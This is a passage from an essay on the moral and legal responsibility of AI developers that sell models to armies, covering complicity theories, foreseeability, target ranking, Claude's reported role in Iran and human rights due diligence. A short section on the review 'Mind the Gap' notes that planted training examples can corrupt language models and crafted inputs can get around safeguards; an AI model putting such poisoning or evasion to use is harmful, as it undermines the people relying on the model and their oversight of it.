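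Jim has a much better case than most military suppliers. Nineteen people will live if he accepts, and the prisoners are begging him to. MacAskill suggests a similar test when he argues that the people Sophie's employer harms would want her to take the job if they understood the facts. A developer could ask the same about civilians near a likely target. They might well prefer its model to a rival's if the model made fewer mistakes, but they would not if its speed led the army to attack five times as many buildings.

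MacAskill also doubts that integrity is a reason to refuse a job when the commitment behind the refusal rests on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, which MacAskill thinks showed more integrity than resigning would have. This is a fair reply to an engineer who refuses all defense work without considering whom it protects, but not to one who has considered that and still thinks ranking these targets is wrong. Since a company's staff will disagree about this, a developer that signs should let individual engineers decline the work, even though a colleague will do it instead.

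The company as a whole should first decide whether ranking targets for this customer, in the wars it is likely to fight, would be wrong even if others were willing to do it. If so, a 90% chance of being replaced doesn't justify taking the contract. If the work is acceptable but carries serious risks, the company can weigh the benefit of averting 28% of the harm by refusing against the good that the contract would do.

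## How far is a model's maker responsible for what an army does with it?

Suppose an army bombs a hospital it knows is full of patients, after software ranked the building high on a list of targets. The commander who ordered the strike committed the wrong. The developer is complicit if it knowingly helped. The power company that supplies the base helped cause the strike, because the computers need electricity, but few people would call it an accomplice. A construction firm later paid to rebuild the hospital benefits from the strike but played no part in it.

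Complicity therefore requires a wrong by someone else. If the strike was justified, a developer that helped with it is not complicit. If the commander acted in good faith and the model misidentified a hospital as a barracks, the developer is not complicit either, but its own carelessness may be the main fault. A developer that signs the sample offer should take separate precautions against deliberate wrongs by its customer and errors by its model.

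*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) warns that when AI produces targets, responsibility is split among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, until none of them is fully responsible for the act. This does happen in practice, but, as with Parfit's two shooters, blaming the developer doesn't reduce the commander's guilt.

### Joining in and knowingly helping

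The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many bombers took part that keeping one on the ground would hardly have changed the destruction. Kutz thinks each crew is accountable anyway, because it intended to do its part in a joint attack. He calls this a participatory intention. It doesn't require wanting the result, so a navigator who hated the mission but flew it anyway still had one.

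Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), start from the help itself. They ask how bad the main wrong was, how much the help contributed to it (including whether it was essential), how freely and knowingly the helper acted, and whether the helper shared the wrongdoer's aim. In outline, they combine the answers like this:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

In the formula, *R* is the helper's responsibility for helping, *B* is the badness of the wrong, *C* is the size of the contribution and *S* is the extent to which the helper shared the aim. Suppose that *B* is 100 for the hospital strike, a developer acted fairly knowingly (*R* = 0.8), and its model contributed a little (*C* = 0.1). If the developer disapproved of the strike, *S* is 0 and its blame is 0.8 × 100 × 0.1 = 8. If it shared the aim and *S* is 20, this adds 0.8 × 20 = 16, for a total of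 24. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows that disapproval removes the blame for sharing the aim without reducing the blame for contributing.

Lepora and Goodin differ from Kutz on how to judge a developer that supplies an army despite disapproving of its war. Lepora and Goodin consider the developer complicit if it knew, or should have known, that it was contributing to a wrong. For Kutz, its complicity depends on what it joined. A company that tunes a model to rank targets is taking part in choosing them, whatever its executives feel about the war. It is harder to say that a company has joined the army's project if it sells the army the same subscription it sells other businesses, because it is mostly pursuing its own project of selling software.

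Kutz's view can also be the stricter of the two. Suppose a developer eagerly helps to plan an unjust attack, but the officers ignore its model's advice and use their own list. On Kutz's view, the developer shares responsibility for the attack because it took part, whereas Lepora and Goodin would put its contribution close to zero. The defence that a rival would have done the work is also weaker on Kutz's view.

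Neither account is fully satisfying alone. On Kutz's, a developer's responsibility depends heavily on how broadly one describes the joint project. The same contract can be described as joining "the defense of the country," which is mostly decent, or "the strike program in this war," which may be terrible. Lepora and Goodin avoid that problem, but their approach implicates nearly every large military supplier, since such a supplier can nearly always expect to contribute to some wrong.

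They accept this because they think complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that many of the killers controlled. Aid workers knew some of the food would strengthen the killers, but many thousands of innocent people needed it too. A developer could similarly argue that its model will probably play a part in some wrongful strikes, and that it accepts this because the model also helps to prevent a war. This is more honest than denying any connection to the strikes, but it requires much better evidence of the benefit than a feeling of patriotism.

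### Is a model like steel or electricity?

Makers of AI often reply that a model is a general-purpose tool. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), says a model's creator can't ensure that nobody does harm with it, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can't. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, a 2024 workshop paper, find this defense appealing at first but then puzzling, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. They conclude that the defense is persuasive only in some circumstances. Comparing models with older technologies helps to show when a military supplier can rely on it.

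A supplier's responsibility depends partly on whether it can separate the harmful uses from the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it also can't do much besides make toast. A computer can do many things, and no simple method will stop every harmful one without ruining what makes it useful. The same is true of a language model. But a developer that can't block every misuse can still decline to support one that the customer has named. The sample offer includes target ranking, so the developer can ask the customer to remove it.

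It also matters how much good a restriction would prevent. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) compares such restrictions to a tax on desirable uses. Strict rules on prescription narcotics work well because those drugs have few desirable uses, and would work much worse if narcotics were also an important fuel or fertilizer. A frontier model has many desirable uses, so banning it because armies might misuse it would prevent a great deal of good. Excluding target ranking from one contract would prevent much less, since students could still use the model for homework and the Pentagon could still use it for maintenance paperwork.

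For the same reason, a developer shouldn't defend a military contract by citing its model's harmless uses elsewhere. Most of a steel company's product may go into bridges and cars, but that doesn't justify a contract to supply bomb casings. The contract should be judged by the mix of uses under it. In the developer's favor, most military work is dull, but a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" allows the mix to change.

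Telephone companies have a different excuse, because courts have treated them as common carriers, which must serve anyone who pays. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cites an old ruling that a railroad must carry passengers even if its officers know they are going to visit a bookmaker. If such companies had to answer for their customers, the argument goes, they would gain a power to police them that they ought not to have. Anyone who thinks elected governments should control armies would have a similar worry, because a developer that is responsible for every strike has a reason to supervise them all.

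Unlike telephone companies, AI developers choose their customers. They publish lists of forbidden uses and close accounts, and they turned down military work for years. A developer could try to become more like a telephone company by signing away its right to object. It would then have less control over later strikes and bear less responsibility for them, but it would still be responsible for giving up that control. Similarly, someone who lends a car to a reckless friend and promises never to ask for it back can't use that promise as an excuse later.

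The defense also weakens as the supplier adapts the product. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with people at commercial AI firms. None said that the ethics of military use was an absolute deal breaker, but they distinguished dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses, from technology for combat. One would probably refuse to build something of "a uniquely military capability". That hesitation is reasonable, because a special-purpose product leaves little doubt about what its maker is contributing to. But general models also raise the question of responsibility, since a customer can use an unmodified one to rank targets. A custom model that refuses less falls between a general model and a special-purpose product, because its maker adapts it to one customer but not to one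 task.

Some people defend the excuse mainly for its effect on innovation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that providers of "platform" technologies enjoy broad protection from lawsuits over misuse, and that AI belongs among these technologies. It adds that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably hold developers liable however careful they had been. That may be a good reason to protect developers from ruinous lawsuits over what strangers do with a chatbot. It has little bearing on whether a company should knowingly help a particular customer do wrong, because a practice can be legally protected and still be shameful.

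### Answering for what one could have foreseen

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that a developer is responsible for uses it could reasonably have foreseen, as well as those it knew about or intended. They imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who has never heard of the machine isn't to blame for setting it off, but someone who throws a rock at a man's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

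Trusilo and Danks consider AI designed for civilians and exclude systems built for security work. They say that even civilian developers can foresee that armies will use their models in combat and in support tasks such as logistics. Developers can also foresee uses in the "gray zone" between peace and war, such as disinformation campaigns. Palantir, for example, demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran a tuned version of an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that anyone had designed the original model for conflict.

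A developer starts out with some responsibility for such uses, in their view, but can reduce or even eliminate it by taking precautions. They ask for three:

- **Testing with different kinds of users.** College students and experienced commanders, say, would try the same military planning task with the model. Comparing their results shows how much the model adds to what an untrained person could do.
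- **Watermarks.** Developers would hide a signal in a model's weights, so that investigators who get hold of a copy can trace it to its maker. They would hide another in its outputs, which developers could check through a restricted clearinghouse.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** Developers would watch for conflict-related use and share what they find through a system that governments lead.

These precautions suit a company worried about terrorists misusing a public model, but they need changes to suit the sample offer. The useful test would compare how many protected buildings officers with the model and officers without it put on their lists. A watermark would add little when everyone already knows the supplier, but on a network with eight suppliers it might help show whose model produced a disputed list. Reporting to the government is awkward when the government is the user, so an inspector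 general or a congressional committee with the right clearances would be a better recipient than the unit that ordered the strike.

Critics can object that the principle is too broad. If a model can do almost anything, then almost everything people do with it is foreseeable. Trusilo and Danks themselves call AI "omni-use". A standard that holds developers responsible for almost every use doesn't help them decide what to avoid. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem for regulators, whose tools often rest on assumptions about task-specific AI that no longer hold for general-purpose models.

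The objection is right about foreseeability alone, but developers foresee some uses in more detail than others. A company that runs a public chatbot knows that some soldier will ask it about artillery, while one that accepts the sample offer knows who will rank targets with its model, and roughly how. The second company may not know which building the army will strike, but it knows enough to test for the likely mistakes.

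In negligence cases, courts deal with a similar difficulty by asking whether someone took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for American lawsuits over harm from foundation models, partly because it is flexible. Judge Learned Hand's famous 1947 version of the test requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. Suppose a $3 million test would cut the chance of a mistaken strike that kills 20 people from 6% to 4%. If each life is valued at $10 million, the test prevents an expected loss of $4 million, so the developer should pay for it. The rule doesn't require developers to prevent burglars' poetry, because there is no sensible precaution against it.

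Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) suggests asking who can notice a risk, and what they are able or willing to do about it. Officers will usually be better placed to notice that a target list uses old addresses, while the developer will be better placed to notice that its model becomes overconfident when reports conflict. Each should answer mainly for the errors they could have caught, and a developer that finds a weakness and doesn't tell the customer has no good excuse.

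### Three suppliers

How much a developer knows, controls and contributes depends on how it supplies its model. The table compares a company that sells to the public and has a soldier among its customers, one that signs a military contract, and one that also sends engineers to work with a military unit.

| | Sells to the public | Signs a contract | Sends engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Some customers are soldiers | Who the customer is and what it plans to do | What the unit is doing, perhaps strike by strike |
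| What it can do about misuse | Close an account, if it notices | Negotiate limits, or leave | Object or fix a fault on the spot |
| Has it joined the army's project? (Kutz) | Hardly | Yes, for the tasks it agreed to support | Yes, clearly |
| How blameworthy is its help? (Lepora and Goodin) | Usually little, because it knows little | More, because it knows more | Most, if it continues after seeing a wrong |

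The first supplier is no longer excused once it learns what is happening. If a company discovers that a militia is using its chatbot to plan massacres and keeps the account open, it is knowingly helping. The publisher of an open-weight model has no account to close, so its main chance to act comes before release.

A signed contract makes it much less plausible that a developer didn't know what its model might be used for. Dean Ball, who worked for the Trump administration, told the writer Yascha Mounk that Anthropic's June 2024 contract with the Pentagon covered intelligence work and "active combat operations". If that is accurate, Anthropic could not have been surprised that Claude had played a part in a military operation, though it might well not have expected that particular operation.

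The company with engineers on site bears the most responsibility and has the best chance to prevent a wrong. OpenAI relies on its cleared engineers to help check that the Pentagon respects the company's limits, but the same engineers may make the model more useful for everything else the unit does. It would be wrong to advise a developer to keep its staff away to escape blame, since a developer that avoids learning about foreseeable harm is still to blame for it. But if engineers have no power to stop a wrong they can see, the company knows about it and can't control it. Before sending engineers, a developer should decide whom they can call and whether it will let them stop work.

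Responsibility also varies among the developer's staff. An engineer who made the model faster for all its users contributed to the target list in about the same way as the power company. An engineer who spent six months improving the list took part in making it. Executives who chose to take the contract are more responsible than either engineer, even if they never saw the code.

### What the law adds

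The law of aiding and abetting covers much less than moral complicity. It applies only if there is a crime, and an army can kill civilians without committing one, either by honest mistake or as the expected side effect of a proportionate attack. International tribunals have generally asked whether the helper gave practical assistance that had a substantial effect on the crime, and knew that it would assist. The statute of the International Criminal Court instead requires that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which would make it harder to convict a supplier who disapproved of the crime. The court tries only individuals, so it could charge executives and engineers but not their company.

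A supplier that knows its product is being used to commit crimes isn't protected by the product's ordinary uses. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced two businessmen to death for supplying Zyklon B, a pesticide, to concentration camps, after finding that they knew the SS was killing people with it. The court acquitted their firm's technician, who had no influence over the sales. No AI contract is as grave as that case, but the court's distinction between people who make decisions and people who carry them out would also apply to a software company.

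It is hard to prove that a company knew how its product would be used when it serves millions of strangers. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use its platform like anyone else. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, expects similar difficulties in a case against a model's maker, which could also argue that the terrorists had got around its safeguards. A company that signed a contract for target ranking could hardly claim that it didn't know its customer. But it might have other protection, because American courts often shield military contractors from lawsuits over equipment built to the government's specifications.

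A separate issue under the laws of war is whether a developer's staff could become lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, a July 2026 analysis for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Mouratidi thinks that few employees would meet this test. On a narrow reading, their work must cause harm in "one causal step" or be an integral part of a coordinated operation, and maintaining existing equipment may not qualify. Experts who wrote a leading manual on cyber warfare could not agree on whether the test covers someone who supplies malware knowing that it is for attacks, but not knowing the target. Mouratidi thinks that only engineers deployed with the forces could plausibly meet the test, and only on a broader reading.

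Mouratidi compares AI companies with arms manufacturers and private military contractors, and finds two important differences. A company that trains a model makes design and data choices that shape how commanders later see the battlefield. Somebody also has to keep monitoring and retraining the model after delivery as the war changes, so armies are buying something closer to a service than a product. As a precedent, IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military.

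This is also the best legal reason to doubt the comparison with steel. A mill can't take back a girder it has sold, but a developer that keeps updating a model repeatedly decides whether to keep helping. If it learns that its model was used for unlawful strikes and then delivers an improved version, it can no longer say that it only sold a tool.

Even staff far from the front may be in some danger, because the buildings and computers they use can become military objectives. Mouratidi cites Iran's recent attacks on Amazon's data centers, apparently a response to the company's role in American and Israeli targeting. A developer that accepts the sample offer should warn its employees and the company that hosts its servers of this risk before the work begins.

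## Can office work be separated from help with killing?

A developer that doesn't want to help choose whom to kill might offer the Pentagon only office work. But many military tasks fall between office work and choosing targets. The table orders six of them by how directly the model's output can lead to a death. The times are approximate because armies work faster during a war.

| Use | What the model produces | Who acts on it | How soon someone may die |
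|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and travel | A completed form | A clerk | The form leads to no death |
| Maintenance | A parts order or repair schedule | A mechanic | Days to months, if the aircraft flies in combat |
| Translation | An English version of a foreign message | An analyst | Hours to months, if the message locates someone |
| Intelligence summaries | A short account of who is where, doing what | Analysts and planners | Hours to weeks |
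| Target ranking | An ordered list of places or people to strike | A commander | Minutes to days |
| Weapon guidance | A course or a target for a missile or drone | An operator with seconds to object, or nobody | Seconds to minutes |

Helping to guide a weapon does not always mean helping to kill. A model that helps shoot down incoming missiles, for example, may kill nobody. Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defense, a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

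The customer can also shorten the process that leads from a task to a death. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual American targeting process. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Other staff match targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, planners write a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Maven puts much of this on one screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a user can select a target that AI has detected, compare aircraft by distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

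### Guns, food and payroll

Philosophers face a similar problem when they debate which civilians an enemy may attack. Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, notes that workers supply armies with weapons and transport, but also with food, shelter and medical care. On the traditional view, which Michael Walzer made famous, people who make what soldiers need in order to fight may be fair targets, but people who make what soldiers would need anyway, as human beings, are not.

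By this standard, payroll belongs with food because soldiers need wages like everyone else, but aircraft maintenance belongs with weapons because nobody needs a working bomber to live. So a developer can't assume that a task is innocent just because it is routine office work.

An army can't fight hungry, so supplying food also helps it kill. Justice Everywhere (2020), a philosophy blog, lists Fabre among the theorists who think a person's liability to attack depends on how much that person contributes to an unjust threat. On that view, a cook who keeps a besieged garrison fighting might be more liable than a worker who makes one shell in a million. Carolina Sartorio objects on the same blog that causation doesn't come in degrees. If she is right, a developer can't defend helping with maintenance paperwork by calling it a small cause of a bombing. It would need another defense, such as that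 it could have known little about the bombing.

The justice of the war matters too. Christie's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* describes a "revisionist" view that judges people by their individual moral responsibility, whether or not they wear a uniform. A revisionist could think it better to arm the victims of an invasion than to feed the invaders. But a developer can decide whether to refuse military work without settling whether an enemy could justly attack its accountants. It takes far more to lose the right not to be killed than to deserve blame, so even people who could never be fair targets may be doing work they ought to refuse.

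### Where the savings go

Another objection to office work is that money saved on one thing can be spent on another. If a model saves the army $50 million a year on clerical work and the army spends a tenth of that on munitions, the developer has in effect paid for $5 million of munitions. But by the same reasoning, a company that sells the army cheap printer paper would also be at fault, and so would every taxpayer. A developer that rejects payroll work for this reason alone would have to reject almost all dealings with a government at war.

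Fungibility matters more when the army is short of skilled people. A clerk who no longer has to process travel forms can't immediately start analyzing satellite images, but a targeting analyst who no longer has to enter data can immediately start finding more targets. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analyzing it. If software halved the time they spent gathering data, they would have about 17 times as long to analyze it. CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. A developer should therefore ask whose time the software will save before classifying a task as office work.

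### When software is part of the weapon

Some analysts think the weapon now includes the software that picks the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the "AI-enabled kill chain" as a weapon system. The kill chain here is the software that combines sensor data, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike. Shoker writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the trigger is the least AI-like part of an AI weapon. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in 2025.

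This argument is convincing for target ranking, because a hurried commander may just approve the top of the list. But calling everything on the same platform a weapon would go too far. Maven also includes a library that uses a language model to help staff follow the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A developer should judge each function separately, but it can't rely on the platform to keep the functions separate.

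### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

News reports said that the Pentagon had used Claude through Palantir in the raid in Venezuela that captured Maduro, but the exact system and the model's tasks are not public.

More is known about Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These figures cover the whole campaign, not just the targets Claude helped choose.

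Accounts of Claude's role in Maven conflict. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. But Defense One calls Claude an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude did not recommend targets directly but helped to coordinate the other programs. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that in early March the Pentagon had still not clarified how it was using Claude.

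These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A program that turns an officer's request for "the most important radar sites" into a query, and arranges the results, affects the ranking even if other software found the sites. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. It therefore seems likely that Claude did more than office work in Iran, but not that it decided which buildings to hit.

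On 28 February an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, but it was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. American intelligence records apparently did not show the change. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Defense One argues that Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could check them. Both explanations could be right, since a faster system also passes on errors in old records more quickly.

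An out-of-date entry for a building seems to have led to the deaths at Minab, and updating such entries is office work. Whatever part AI played, the case counts against the view that clerical work is safely distant from killing.

### Are commercial models fit for targeting?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that debate about military AI has concentrated on whether models could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected the intelligence and targeting work that armies already do with AI. They did not run an experiment. They reviewed security research and reported military uses, and reached three main conclusions:

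- Developers train commercial models on personal data and can't reliably remove it afterwards. An adversary might extract that data and use it to find or track people.
- Commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. Someone could plant harmful examples in the web pages from which a model learns, or craft inputs that get around its safeguards.
- Developers can't fully trace the data and labor behind their models, although military systems normally require such records.

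Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armies may need models that aren't derived from commercial ones, but warn that these would still make mistakes. Their main example of harm is a group of Israeli systems, including Lavender, that used personal data to find targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that those systems were not general-purpose models, so the example shows the harm bad data can do in targeting but not how often Claude or ChatGPT would make mistakes.

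Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but better performance doesn't remove the security problem. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a small number of planted examples can corrupt a language model of any size. They conclude that such models should probably be "nowhere near a targeting decision loop" for the foreseeable future. Office work is also at risk, because a corrupted model that handles maintenance records could ground a squadron.

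### Three disputed phrases

A developer that wants to avoid helping with killing has to define its limit, and a drone trial shows how hard that is. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's open-source models were part of a Pentagon trial to build drone swarms. Shoker, discussing the report, says the model's job was to turn speech into digital commands. An OpenAI spokesperson said the work would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker responds that this leaves the limit unclear, because people can read the policy as covering the whole weapon or only the speech tool.

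Later that month OpenAI published a red line against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". A tool that passes on an officer's words may not direct anything, but one that works out what "clear the ridge" means for each of forty drones probably does. The contract's exclusion is narrower, because it depends on a rule requiring human control and covers only using the model to "independently direct" such weapons. OpenAI's other protection, running the model on its own cloud, wouldn't help in a case like the trial, because anyone can run an open-source model without the company.

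Anthropic's exception covers fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. By that definition, a weapon is not fully autonomous if an operator has ten seconds to cancel its attack, though that may be too little time for the operator to be useful. Shoker also points out that Amodei might one day accept weapons with less human supervision than American policy now expects, once they are reliable enough. Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, goes further in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), calling Anthropic's position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy" because the company supported the campaign in Iran. His criticism is partly fair. A limit based on reliability is coherent, but it is meant to prevent mistakes and loss of oversight, not to keep the company out of killing.

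The third phrase, "**appropriate levels of human judgment**", comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The directive sets out when a weapon needs extra review, in which three senior officials must approve it before development and three must approve it again before use. As Lawfare explains, the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon.

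The table applies each phrase to four versions of an attack swarm.

| What happens | OpenAI's red line | OpenAI's contract | Anthropic's exception | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model transcribes orders, and a person picks each target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No senior review |
| The model transcribes orders, and other software picks targets without approval | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably barred | Senior review |
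| The model picks targets, and an operator has ten seconds to object | Barred | Unclear | Unclear | Senior review |
| The model picks targets and attacks alone | Barred | Barred only if a rule requires human control | Barred | Senior review |

None of these phrases clearly covers the target ranking in the sample offer, so a developer could observe all three limits and still help choose every target in a war. A ranked list is not an autonomous weapon if a commander approves each strike, and the directive does not cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive also does not bind the CIA.

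The wording could be better. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved draft rules that would require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to target one. Also that June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A contract that cites the directive should therefore name the edition, as OpenAI's does.

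### The same problem with spying

Intelligence work is just as hard to divide. Amodei supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence and rejects it for mass domestic surveillance, but much spying fits neither category. Suppose a model summarizes a call between an arms dealer in Istanbul and his cousin in Ohio. The target is foreign, but the summary contains an American's words. If an analyst then asks the model for everything the government has on the cousin, the analyst is surveilling an American, but not on a mass scale.

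OpenAI's amended contract would bar that search if it counts as "deliberate tracking", but Anthropic's exception might not, because the search concerns only one person. An agency might also buy the location records of ten million phones in the United States to find a single foreign agent. Anthropic's word "mass" seems to cover this, but the agency could tell OpenAI that it never intended to track the other phones' owners. A developer that wants to prevent both uses should bar deliberate searches for individual Americans and bulk analysis of Americans' data for any purpose.

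Neither company's limit protects a shopkeeper in Nairobi whose messages an American agency intercepts. There is a legal reason, since the American constitution and surveillance laws protect Americans far more than foreigners. But if the worry is that AI can combine harmless pieces of information into a picture of anyone's life, it applies to foreigners too, and the picture of a foreigner's life may also end up in a target database.

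### What engineers said in 2019 and 2021

Two surveys asked American technology workers which military work they would find acceptable. Both predate ChatGPT and the present contracts, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to what staff think now. Georgetown's CSET surveyed AI professionals in 2019 and published the results in 2020. The RAND Corporation surveyed software engineers in 2021 and published its results in 2022. CSET later compared the two surveys.

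| | CSET | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | About 160 AI professionals at US companies | 1,178 software engineers from top universities, large Silicon Valley firms and defense contractors |
| Response rate | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| What it asked | Would you work on Pentagon AI projects? | Are you comfortable with these military uses? |
| General result | 38% positive, 40% neutral, under 25% negative | Most were comfortable with a wide variety of uses |
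| Results by use | More willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield or back-office work | 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force; "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses |

About 99% of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have had unusual opinions. Still, the answers don't fit a simple division between office work and killing. RAND's "protective and non-battlefield" group included auditing payments, but also shooting down unmanned weapons and organizing battlefield supplies. Many respondents were also concerned about AI that recommends lethal force and leaves the decision to a person, which is close to target ranking. In the CSET survey, back-office work was less attractive than humanitarian work, so a developer that accepts only back-office work may avoid a revolt but still have engineers who aren't keen to do it.

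### Sorting the sample offer

Maintenance paperwork is separate enough from killing for a developer to accept the work, unless the developer thinks the army's war is so unjust that it should not help keep the aircraft flying. The contract should limit the model to parts, schedules and repair records. If planners use the model to decide which bombers to repair first for that night's raid, it is helping to plan the raid.

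Summaries of intercepted messages need limits on where they can be sent. Using a summary to warn of an attack is easier to defend than using one to show a strike team where a man sleeps, though a single message may contain information for both. The developer could require each summary to link to the original message, and someone who knows the language to check the original before anyone adds a name or an address to a target database.

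Ranking targets is help with killing, even when a human approves each strike. A developer that accepts this work should do so because it thinks the army's targets are justified and its model will reduce mistakes, not because the software doesn't fire the weapons. One that refuses should avoid the word "direct" in its contract and exclude "finding, ranking or recommending people or places for attack, whether or not a person approves". It could also supply a separate copy of the model for maintenance, with access to parts records but not to the target database. An officer could still paste in a list of buildings and ask for a ranking, but that would break the contract and be much slower than using Maven.

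## How to check a military customer before and after the sale

A limit in a contract does little good if the developer can't tell whether the customer respects it. The standard way to check is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company finds, prevents and answers for any harm to people that its business is linked to. It comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011.

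The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. But according to the official commentary, which Shift publishes online, a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws" and applies whether or not governments meet their own obligations. A developer that has agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes" therefore still has to ask whether a lawful use would violate someone's rights.

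During armed conflicts, companies should also respect the law of war. That law lets an army kill enemy soldiers but requires it to distinguish them from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Under the principles, a developer may therefore supply a model that ranks targets, but it should find out whether the customer follows these rules.

### From policy to remedy

The process has six parts:

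1. **Policy.** The company publishes a commitment to human rights and tells its business partners about it.
2. **Assessment.** It works out whom its products could harm and how, and consults those people or someone who can speak for them.
3. **Action.** It changes the product, the contract or the sale to prevent the harm.
4. **Tracking.** It checks whether the changes worked.
5. **Reporting.** It tells outsiders what it found and did.
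6. **Remedy.** It helps to put right any harm that it caused or contributed to.

A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. Under the principles, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. In the sample offer, target ranking would come first even if it made up only 2% of the queries, because it could lead to deaths, which can't be undone.

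What the company must then do depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. Shift's *Pillar 2* draws this distinction, and the examples below apply it to the sample offer.

| Relation to the harm | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its engineers copy intercepted private messages and train a public model on them | Stop, prevent a repeat and provide a remedy |
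| Contributing | It removes safeguards for a unit that it knows is attacking civilians | Stop its own part, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help with a remedy |
| Directly linked | Despite careful checks, officers secretly use the maintenance model to choose homes to bomb | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider leaving |

Leverage here means the ability to change what the customer does. Ruggie (2016), who wrote the principles, explained that a company with only a direct link to abuses must still be able to end the relationship, particularly if the abuses are severe and "no progress is evident in reasonable time".

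Companies have a reason to put themselves in the last row, as only linked to the harm, because companies in that row aren't obliged to help victims. Whether they belong there depends on how far they made the harm possible, what they knew or should have known, and how good their precautions were. A developer that was only linked to an abuse can therefore become a contributor without changing its product, if it learns of the abuse and carries on.

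### What a war adds

*Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), a guide from the UN Development Programme and a UN working group, says that a company in a conflict zone should examine its effects on the conflict as well as on people. The company needs to know who is fighting, what they are fighting about and what could make the violence worse. Sancroft, a consultancy, warns in its summary of the guide, *Life During Wartime*, that business in such places "is never neutral".

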